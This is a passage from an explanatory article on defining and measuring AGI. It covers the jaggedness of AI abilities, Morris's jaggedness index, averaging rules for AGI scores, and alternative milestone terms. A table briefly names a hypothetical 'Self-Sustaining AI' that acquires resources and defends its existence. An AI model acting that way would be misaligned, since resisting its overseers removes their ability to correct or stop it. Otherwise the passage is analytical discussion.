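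A proper check would apply factor analysis to many AI models, as psychologists do with people. Hendrycks's group cites two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities rise with the amount of computing used in training. This resembles a general ability, but it doesn't show that the remaining differences between models divide into the ten abilities on the list. Models also share much of their training data and many of their methods, so results from 50 models are less informative than those from 50 unrelated people.

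Some machine abilities have no human counterpart. Burnell and colleagues note that people take in text through sight or touch, while a language model receives it directly as tokens. The model therefore doesn't need to see the letters, but it is also prone to spelling mistakes. Other systems perceive their surroundings with lasers or generate images directly. The researchers call their list a starting point and think some parts of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for machines. They also say that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects performance in real work.

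Both lists are still useful for finding things that people can do and machines can't. Forgetting a client's name is a failure whichever heading it belongs under. The headings matter more when someone adds up the points or infers a whole ability from a few tasks.

Aguilera Briones credits the AGI score with fixing its ten categories in advance. Nobody can narrow them to a system's strengths after seeing its results without declaring the change. But the definition doesn't say whether performing only when prompted is enough. A model that answers well but never starts a task on its own could get a high score, and it would not meet OpenAI's requirement that the system be "highly autonomous".

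Hendrycks and colleagues list other limits. Their examples are in English and lean towards American culture, and the knowledge tests cover only some subjects. They also note that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is a higher standard than a college degree.

They are most cautious about the total score and recommend publishing the capability profile alongside it. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and they say this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone could call such a system generally intelligent, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes another way to combine the ten results.

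## The jaggedness index and the problem of averaging uneven abilities

GPT-5's overall AGI score was 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. The term "jagged" for such an uneven profile comes from an experiment on management consultants.

### The consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. A first version of the paper came out in September 2023. Each consultant did one task without AI to measure their ability. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

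About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market. They worked through 18 tasks, such as dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well. Graders scored the work from 1 to 10, and the average was 4.4 for consultants without AI, 5.7 for those with GPT-4 and 5.9 for those who also had the introduction. The AI users finished 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Consultants who had done worse on the first task gained the most.

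The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. On average, AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. (The paper's abstract gives this as "19%", but the relative drop is about 23%.) Graders who did not know the correct answer still rated the AI users' reasoning as more coherent, even when the conclusion was wrong.

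Dell'Acqua's group called the boundary between these kinds of work a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The evidence that using GPT-4 can make work worse comes from a single task, which the researchers revised until GPT-4 struggled with it. The result proves that such tasks exist in ordinary consulting, but not how common they are. It also measures people using a model, so some of the harm came from consultants who trusted GPT-4 too much. Most writers now use "jagged" to describe the model's own abilities.

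### Moravec's paradox

Researchers noticed that mach abilities were uneven before anyone called them "jagged". In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. The usual explanation is that our ancestors evolved to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard, although it may need much less computing.

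Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He says that nobody has tested it, that it can't predict which problems AI will find easy, and that it mainly reflects what AI researchers think is worth working on. His last point is plausible. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines attract no attention, and few researchers attempt tasks that are hopeless for both, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy for one and hard for the other, as the paradox claims.

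Moravec's contrast also doesn't explain the consultants' results, because both of their assignments were desk work and neither needed the skills of a one-year-old. The frontier that Dell'Acqua's group found separates some abstract reasoning tasks from others.

### Weaknesses that lasted and weaknesses that didn't

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd compares the strengths and weaknesses of models as of early 2026. They knew more languages than any person and performed at expert level on programming tasks lasting several hours and on science questions with known answers. But he rated them below almost all humans at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as hiring a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

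Lists like this go out of date quickly. In an October 2025 talk, published as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Georgetown University policy researcher Helen Toner described models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but had trouble saying whether two lines crossed once or twice. Those models were already a year old. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that language models don't learn new tasks permanently, a weakness that may last longer.

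Here is how some of the best-known weaknesses stand in autumn 2026:

| Weakness | Earlier evidence | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41%; people averaged about 64% | Gone; GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% |
| Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game | Best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50% in spring 2026 | Largely gone; GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
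| Finishing a Pokémon game | Todd, early 2026 | Doubtful even then; Gemini 2.5 Pro finished one in May 2025 with a harness built for the game |
| Managing projects that last for days | Todd, early 2026 | Uncertain; newer models have replaced the ones he discussed |
| Coping with people who try to trick it | Toner, 2025; Todd, early 2026 | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Learning permanently from experience | Mollick; Todd, early 2026 | Probably remains; the ARC tests don't measure it |
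| Making a sandwich | Todd, early 2026 | Remains, unless the model controls a robot |

Many examples of what AI can't do no longer hold, so a claim that "AI can't do X" needs a date and the name of a model. But the general pattern remains, and *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, June 2026) still described AI's abilities as profoundly uneven, even across similar problems.

### How the index works

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure jaggedness that starts with choosing a list of tasks. They suggest basing the list on mental abilities, on practical skills such as writing and coding, or on what people use AI for. A list of mental abilities is short, whereas one database of professional skills has about 14,000 entries.

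The researchers then compare the model with people on each task:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, $\mu_i$ is the human average, and $\sigma_i$ is the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. A $z_i$ of 1 means the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. Computers can be millions of times better than people at some tasks, and one such task would outweigh the rest, so Morris and colleagues cut off values at 3 and −3.

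The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the resulting values:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i-\bar{z}\right)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $\bar{z}$ is the average of the $z_i$. The index runs from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means that the model is above or below people by the same amount on every task. A model that is equally bad at every task therefore also scores 0, so anyone using the index needs the average as well.

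The paper's worked example uses two Gemini models. The mathematics test is the 2025 AIME, a 15-question competition for strong secondary-school students, and the visual test is ARC-AGI-1.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| $z$ for mathematics | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
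| $z$ for visual reasoning | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average $z$ | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics, the calculation is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two values, so 1.99 and −1.02 give 1.50. The newer model improved at both tasks, but much more at the visual one, and the index fell by 0.60.

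### Why two tasks prove no trend

Morris and colleagues say they chose these benchmarks only to illustrate the method. They also write that the change indicates Gemini's capabilities are becoming smoother, but two tasks are too few to support that conclusion. If the second task had been remembering a conversation from last week, the index might well have risen, because mathematics improved and that kind of memory probably didn't.

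The human scores on the two tests also come from different groups. AIME entrants have already done well in an earlier contest, while the ARC-AGI-1 figures come from ordinary adults. Most adults would get very few AIME questions right, so if the models were compared with them, both would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and the indices would be about 2.01 and 1.26. The index would still fall, but Gemini 3 Pro's would be more than a third higher than it is in the paper.

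A perfect AIME score corresponds to a $z$ of 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could have gained only 0.51 more in mathematics, compared with 2.59 on ARC-AGI-1, the visual test. Almost any large improvement would therefore have narrowed the gap. A model that got everything right on both tests would show no weakness on either, but its index would still be 0.47 because a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is only 1.57 standard deviations above the human average.

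It is also hard to say what counts as a high index, because the baseline is the average of many people, and individuals are uneven too. Suppose people's results on the two tests follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.5. About 7% of people would have an index of at least 0.91, but fewer than one in 300 would reach 1.50. On these assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro would be unusually uneven by human standards, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would be extremely uneven. Publishing the spread of the index among real people would make the index much easier to interpret.

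The index does not capture some kinds of unevenness. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies in which larger models did worse on certain benchmarks, extra reasoning lowered accuracy, or performance collapsed as problems became more complex. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that even within a single task, a small change in wording or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

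These local failures matter because users can't easily predict them. Two assistants might each process 90% of a firm's invoices correctly. One fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, so the firm can give those to a clerk. The other fails on invoices that look like all the rest, so somebody has to check every one. An index that treated invoices as one task would give both assistants the same score.

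### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

The jaggedness index describes unevenness without deciding how much it should count against a system. Any single AGI score has to decide that. GPT-5's ten results from Hendrycks and colleagues were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of 10. Different rules turn the same ten numbers into very different totals:

| Rule | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by ten | 57% |
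| Median: the midpoint of the scores in order | 50% |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the tenth root | 0% |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 0% |

With an arithmetic mean, a high score in one ability can offset a low score in any other. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, much like the reading of DeepMind's levels that rates a system by its weakest capability. The geometric mean lies between the two when all scores are above zero, but a single zero makes it zero.

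*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, proposes a compromise. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is a system's score on ability $i$, between 0 and 1, and $n$ is the number of abilities. When $p$ is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores even more. A system with scores of 90% and 10% gets 50%, 30% and 18% under these three rules, while one with 50% on both abilities gets 50% every time.

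Fourati calculates the result for every value of $p$ from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This coherence measure is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. His GPT-5 figure is based on the earlier total of 58%, but applying his method to the ten scores above gives about 23%, so the revision makes little difference to the result.

Fourati's treatment of zero scores matters much more. A single zero would make many of the averages zero, so he replaces it with 0.000001. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but the true value is zero, and using 0.001 as the replacement would have given about 31%.

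The coherence measure has some of the same sensitivity. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for long-term memory storage instead of 0%, its coherence result would have risen from about 23% to 36%. Raising its speed score from 30% to 100%, a much larger improvement, would have brought the result only to about 26%. Fourati wants small gains in the weakest ability to count heavily, but a gain from 0% to 1% could come from a single lucky answer.

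He supports the measure by comparing it with other benchmarks. GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. This may well be a coincidence. Under his method, a system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero for memory storage gets about 38%, but GPT-5.6 Sol later scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Its two scores would therefore be far apart unless its memory had also improved a great deal.

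After a brain operation in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests and could hold a conversation. A rule that gives a mind an overall score of zero for lacking one ability would rate him as having no general intelligence, which seems wrong. But he needed care for the rest of his life, and an employer who looked only at his average score across abilities would have badly overestimated what he could do.

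This is a reason to choose the rule according to the question. An average fairly summarizes how much of the human range a system covers. Someone deciding whether the system can work alone needs to know its lowest scores on the abilities the job requires. Whatever the formula, one number isn't enough to answer both questions. Fourati's 24% is particularly hard to interpret because it doesn't correspond to a share of tasks or to any group of people.

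### Why abilities are uneven

Models' abilities are uneven partly because they learn largely from text, so they learn best what people write down. Toner describes a colleague who manages her research centre's money. The colleague has to know which guidance documents are out of date, whom to ask for an exception, and whether that person prefers an email or a call. This isn't intellectually difficult, but very little of it is written anywhere. A computer program, by contrast, is already text that someone can paste into a model.

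Another cause of uneven abilities, which the ARC Prize Foundation also gives, is that a computer can check answers in some subjects but not in others. Where it can, developers have a model attempt a problem many times and strengthen whatever led to a correct answer. Toner contrasts this with planning a child's summer around camps, friends and reviews, where it is hard for a computer to check which plan was right. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI developer quoted by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, likewise says that models "spike" near subjects with checkable answers.

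Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, put this into mathematical form. They treat training effort as a limited resource and prove that concentrating it on some abilities makes improvement uneven. The proof assumes that an ability improves roughly in proportion to the training effort it receives, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. Their more interesting predictions are that a larger model with the same narrow training goal should remain uneven, and that adding goals for neglected abilities should help those abilities catch up.

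Shu and Wei allow for an exception when training in one ability also improves another. People seem to benefit from this much more than models do. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. If he is right, developers have to train models separately for many skills that a person would pick up while learning others.

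AI systems also seem jagged partly because people compare them with humans. Evolution gave nearly everyone the same basic abilities, so people find it strange when a system can prove theorems but can't find its way around a room. Morris and colleagues accept that jaggedness is a human-centred idea. If language models were the standard, people would be jagged, since they can make breakfast but speak only a few languages.

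### Whether the unevenness will fade

Toner expects this unevenness to last, partly because so much work is hard to check or depends on unwritten context. She also notes that in some settings, such as warfare or a public website, people try to make a system fail, while an AI assisting a scientist faces no such opponent. Another reason she gives is that AI lags at physical work, which is part of some jobs that look purely mental. An event planner, for example, can do most things by video call but still does better after walking through the venue.

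She presents three versions of the opposing view. Some people expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could do everything a human remote worker does, so employers wouldn't need to adapt. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. She also cites a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated researcher. A single line cannot represent a system that performs at an expert's level in one subject and a small child's in another.

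Morris and colleagues agree with Toner, but concede that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. Mollick thinks AI could become extremely capable without ever quite being able to do everything people do, especially if permanent learning turns out to be harder than companies hope.

The record since Toner's talk fits her explanation fairly well. Models have overcome their weakness at grid puzzles and unfamiliar games, where a computer can check success. Permanent learning seems to have improved less, and it is much harder to reward quickly and reliably. A few examples can't settle the matter, and these also show that a weakness can disappear within months once developers find a way to train for it.

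Automating AI research wouldn't by itself remove Toner's difficulty, because a research system trying to improve a model's event planning would still need a way to tell good plans from bad ones. But people become good event planners after a few dozen events, even with vague and delayed feedback, so learning under these conditions is possible. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether someone solves Sutskever's problem by finding a method that generalises as well as people do. If someone does, many of the gaps could close together, but otherwise developers will have to close them one at a time.

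Even then, the two sides may be predicting different things. Toner accepts that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all tasks. A system that was slightly better than the best event planner and a million times faster than any accountant would still be very uneven, even if it had no weakness relative to people. The jaggedness index would not measure this unevenness, because it cuts off everything above 3. Such a system would satisfy almost any definition of AGI that covers mental work.

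Morris's group suggests that very jagged AI systems will tend to work alongside people, who can cover the weak spots. A smoother system might have little effect on employment until it became cheaper than human workers, and then replace them quickly. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis, but it gives employers and governments a reason to track which weaknesses remain as well as average performance.

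## Proposals to replace AGI with several narrower terms

Because AI abilities improve unevenly, a system can meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another. Helen Toner, who expects the unevenness to last, argued in 2026 that people should therefore stop using the term. Other writers propose keeping it but dividing it into types, or naming particular abilities that matter whether or not a system is general.

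### Why one meaning became several

Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. Twenty years ago every AI program was far outside the cloud, so it hardly mattered which definition a speaker had in mind. Today's best systems are inside it. They meet some definitions but fall well short of others, so speakers now need more specific terms.

Toner points to serious people who announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. One person may use "AGI" for OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another for an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and another for a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. These three people could agree on every fact about o3 and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

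Toner thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was below human level in most ways but general in a way earlier systems were not. People then coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence" for such systems, which she drily calls "obviously a totally different thing".

She would replace the word differently depending on what the speaker wants to convey. Someone who means only that AI could become far better than it is now can say so, or say "superintelligence". Someone who predicts a sudden change in how the world works should name the event that would cause it and explain why. She suggests four:

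- fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability as AI systems improve AI;
- AI that is as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses;
- self-sufficient AI, which would not need people for energy, chips or anything else and could therefore dispense with them;
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

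For people who expect a radical transformation, Toner recommends even more concrete events, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

Toner's milestones are easier to discuss than AGI, but some are much easier to test than others. A company can find out whether its AI research continues when its researchers stay home, but no accepted test would show that a system is conscious. "Superintelligence" may also become confusing. Toner admits that the term is just as fuzzy as AGI and works only because current systems are still far from it. One reader commented on her post that misleading definitions of it had already begun to appear.

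### Minimal, full and jagged AGI

Shane Legg keeps the term AGI but distinguishes two stages, which he described in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder summarises the interview in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

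Legg expects full AGI to arrive several years after minimal AGI. Full AGI is a very high standard because no single person has the whole range of abilities it requires; Einstein, for example, did not compose great symphonies.

He also proposes a test in which the system has to pass all the typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people get access to every detail of it and spend months looking for weak points. If they find none, it has reached the goal. The search makes the test harder to game, because developers can prepare a system for a published list of tasks but not for testers who keep inventing new ones.

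But testers who searched for months would find weak points in any person. Psychologists know of many optical illusions and reasoning errors that affect nearly everyone. For a fair test, the testers would have to ignore weaknesses that most people share, and they would need a rule for how often a system may fail at something people find easy.

Ethan Mollick's "jagged AGI" has no such minimum. In April 2025, he applied the term to o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He considered them superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to tell which tasks they could do well. Mollick concedes that a calculator is also superhuman at some things and unreliable at others, but these models could do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some they had not been specifically trained for.

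A system with many strengths and one glaring weakness could therefore be a jagged AGI but not a minimal one. Mollick's term describes the models of 2025 well, but it makes a poor milestone because he doesn't specify how many areas are "enough". He said he did not know whether o3 and Gemini 2.5 were AGI.

### Terms for particular jobs and effects

"Transformative AI" describes AI by the effect it could have. Todd credits the definition to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who used the term for AI that could cause social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A system could qualify by being brilliant at scientific research, even if it could not do most other jobs.

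Todd likes this emphasis on consequences, but he points out that the definition doesn't specify which abilities would produce them. The standard is also high, since by his account economic growth stayed at a steady 2% even as electricity, computers and the internet changed daily life. Calling a system transformative before the transformation happens is a forecast that people can reasonably dispute.

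The *AI Futures Model* (2025) from AI Futures Project, a group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, instead names a sequence of abilities. The first is the Automated Coder, which could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. To estimate when one will arrive, the forecasters start with METR's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. They extend the trend and guess how long the horizon would have to be for an Automated Coder. Then they adjust for possible slowdowns in the supply of computing power and for the help that AI gives its own developers.

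Even if AI automated the coding, research would still require choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results, a skill the forecasters call "research taste". A Superhuman AI Researcher has as much research taste as the best human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete.

The next milestone, a Superintelligent AI Researcher, has to beat the company's best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median researcher. The group defines artificial superintelligence in the same way, but it covers virtually all cognitive tasks and measures the best person's lead over the median professional. In chess, if the median professional had a rating of 2,500 and the world champion 2,850, the champion's lead would be 350 points, so the system would need a rating of 3,550. This is easy to calculate in chess because ratings predict who will win, but few other professions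 have a similar measure.

Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, falls between these two milestones and is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is the first milestone that requires breadth. The forecasters warn that their model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so their account of this step calls for particular caution.

Hendrycks and colleagues list seven types of AI that they consider strategically important. The list includes AGI and superintelligence, and they say that some of the other types could arrive before AGI and some after it. Here are the other five alongside the terms from Legg, Mollick, Karnofsky and AI Futures:

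| Term | Source | What it requires | Does it need breadth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Legg | Doing the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | Yes |
| Full AGI | Legg | Covering the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements | Yes, more than any one person has |
| Jagged AGI | Mollick | Superhuman ability in enough areas to change work and life | Many strengths, but no minimum elsewhere |
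| Transformative AI | Karnofsky | Being able to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution | No |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | Replacing an AI company's entire coding staff | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | Fully automating AI research and development | No |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | Beating the best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median one | No |
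| TED-AI | AI Futures Project | Matching or beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI Futures Project | Beating the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Pandemic AI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Engineering and producing new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | No |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Designing and carrying out complex attacks on critical infrastructure | No |
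| Self-Sustaining AI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Operating indefinitely, acquiring resources and defending its existence | Some, but not the full human range |
| Recursive AI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Doing all AI research and development without people and producing markedly better systems | No |
| Replacement AI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Doing almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | Yes |

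The terms "self-sustaining" and "self-sufficient" sound alike but differ in meaning. A program that earned money online and used it to rent servers might be "self-sustaining", but it would not be "self-sufficient" in Toner's sense, because it would depend on people to run the power stations and make the chips.

### An AI researcher that can't keep a household budget

Suppose a company has a system that runs all of its AI research without human help. It proposes experiments, writes the code, interprets the results and trains a better model. The company then gives it access to a family's bank account and tells it to keep spending below $4,000 for a month. By the third week, it has paid the electricity bill twice and forgotten that the parents wanted to save $300 for a school trip.

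Uneven abilities of this kind are plausible because research produces more written records and checkable results than family life does. Todd also thinks AI might automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. However, research projects can last for months, so a system that could manage one might well handle money better than this system does.

The system is an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher. The system is also a Recursive AI if the model it trains is much better. To be a Superintelligent AI Researcher, it would have to be far enough ahead of the company's best researcher, but its trouble with the budget would not matter.

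A system that loses track of household bills over a month is not a minimal AGI, because most adults can manage a household budget, and so it is not a full AGI either. It is probably not TED-AI, though that case is closer. "Virtually all" cognitive tasks leaves room for exceptions, and budgeting alone could be one, but the system would probably also lose track of a patient's treatment or a building project. Those failures are too broad to count as an exception, and they also rule out Replacement AI.

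If the system also excels at law, medicine and writing, it fits Mollick's term "jagged AGI". If it can do only AI research, it is a very powerful narrow AI. Nobody could be sure yet whether it is transformative AI. Its successors might transform the economy, or the research might stall because the company ran out of computing power.

Even "automated AI research" has more than one meaning. Todd suggests calling AI research automated once losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the human researchers. A laboratory that would keep 60% of its pace without its researchers and 30% without its AI would pass this test, but it would not have a Superhuman AI Researcher, because the people still contribute.

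The order in which these abilities arrive can change a forecast considerably. If current systems lack five abilities they need for minimal AGI, and developers add one a year, minimal AGI is five years away. But if a system automates AI research after two years and triples the pace, the remaining three abilities take one more year, and minimal AGI arrives after three years. Someone who extended the trend from the first two years would still have predicted five.

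The real effect could be much smaller, because experiments need computing power no matter how quickly a system thinks of them. In some of AI Futures' simulations, superintelligence follows a Superhuman AI Researcher within months, while in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more computing power. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow in less than three.

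A law that applied only to AGI, and defined it by breadth, could take effect too late. It would not cover the research system, even if that system were about to produce much more capable successors. Nor would it cover an AI that could design a pandemic pathogen but do little else. A government worried about these abilities has to name them in the law.

AI might instead be able to do most office work before it can do original research. Mass unemployment would then be the more urgent problem, and there might be more time to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

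### Whether to keep the word

Todd agrees with Toner that precise terms are better, but while people still say "AGI", he wants it to mean AI that is better than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. He argues that AI that can do a narrower range of tasks than people will remain a tool that makes workers more productive. A system that could do almost everything people do could act independently, so its arrival would be more like growth in the workforce, or even the appearance of a new species.

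He also worries that announcing AGI too early may lead people to ignore warnings about more capable systems, because they will have seen life go on much as before.

The AI researcher with the budgeting problem is a counterexample to part of Todd's argument. It can do far fewer kinds of work than a person can, but it works independently and could greatly speed up AI progress. Todd seems to recognise this, since he lists automated AI research separately as something that could come first. Human-level ability is still a sensible threshold for effects on the workforce, but other large effects could begin before AI reaches it.

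Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, who developed the jaggedness index, keep the idea of generality but treat it as a minimum level of ability. They say that measuring this baseline can give early warning of new peaks in ability, even while some weaknesses remain. It would give no such warning for the research system, whose baseline is low despite its peak.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), another DeepMind report, keeps AGI as the human-level point on a continuum that runs through superintelligence to a theoretical limit, "Universal AI". The continuum is convenient for discussing what might come after AGI, but a system that could do only AI research has no obvious place on it. Grades of breadth would help somewhat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-grade scheme, as described by Lassiter and Bent, requires success across most areas of human cognition for the fourth grade and all of them for the fifth.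 The research system would be well below the fourth.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, reject generality as a goal altogether. Like Chollet, they regard human intelligence as specialised. Computers easily beat Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest chess player in history, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

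Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to this kind of argument in December 2025. He said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis is describing a brain without those limits.

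The argument for specialisation relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. Goldfeder's group adds that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of an infinite number of tasks. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins, and the group doubts that a system that also folded laundry would be as good at predicting protein structures.

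But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, the vast majority of which have no pattern to learn. Real tasks overlap, so training on one can help with another. Reading well, for example, helps with both law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can benefit each other, and that some models achieve breadth by sending each query to specialised parts. Such a model is still a single system to a user, and it could satisfy a definition of AGI.

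Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, as well as useful tasks people can't do. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. Their definition requires more breadth than minimal AGI does, even though they refuse to call this kind of intelligence general. They drop the requirement that a system already have all the skills. The AI researcher could fail at budgeting today and still qualify, if it could learn to budget better than people and do the same for every other human task.

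The paper acknowledges that its definition is close to Chollet's, though it rejects using people as the benchmark. It calls the definition in OpenAI's charter impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing, but its own definition has the same problem. Someone measuring the speed of learning would also have to decide which tasks to test, and the paper doesn't define "useful".

### Judging a definition before judging a system

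In 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a framework for settling public claims that AGI has arrived. It contains no new definition of AGI. Instead, it rates existing ones as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Testability:** competent people could apply the definition and agree on the result.
- **Generality:** it fixes a broad range of areas in advance, or requires the system to cope with conditions it wasn't prepared for.
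- **Autonomy:** it states whether the system has to set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts.
- **Comparison:** it specifies the standard or the group of people that the system has to match.
- **Stability:** the rule keeps a comparable meaning over time, and nobody changes it after seeing the results.

Aguilera Briones does not add up the ratings, because a total would hide the differences between definitions. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. For OpenAI's original contract with Microsoft, the audit would record that OpenAI stood to gain from its own declaration of AGI, though a financial interest does not by itself make a definition wrong.

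The framework's test case is the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the AGI score and Chollet's definition did not support it, and the economic definitions could not be used to judge it without evidence that AI could replace workers. The task-performance definition received low ratings for generality, autonomy and comparison, partly because anyone making the claim could choose tasks and people that favoured the models.

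These verdicts rely on sources from 2024 and 2025, so they don't apply to the models of autumn 2026. Aguilera Briones also selected and rated the definitions alone, and acknowledges that independent raters still need to test the framework.

The paper also argues that definitions of AGI serve different purposes. A rule that triggers safety measures should tolerate false alarms. A contract that transfers billions of dollars needs a much more reliable test, and a forecaster needs a measure that can be tracked over time. One definition is unlikely to suit all three uses.

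Narrower terms should be easier to test, since a company's coding staff is easier to identify than "all cognitive tasks". They do not settle who certifies the result. Usually, only the company can see whether its human researchers have become unnecessary, and it might have reasons to announce this early or keep it secret.

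## The AGI questions put to forecasters

A prediction of when AGI will arrive needs a definition that others can later judge as met or unmet, but many predictions lack one. For example, Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, which graded a list of forecasts, rated this one mostly false but noted that AI's uneven capabilities made it hard to evaluate.

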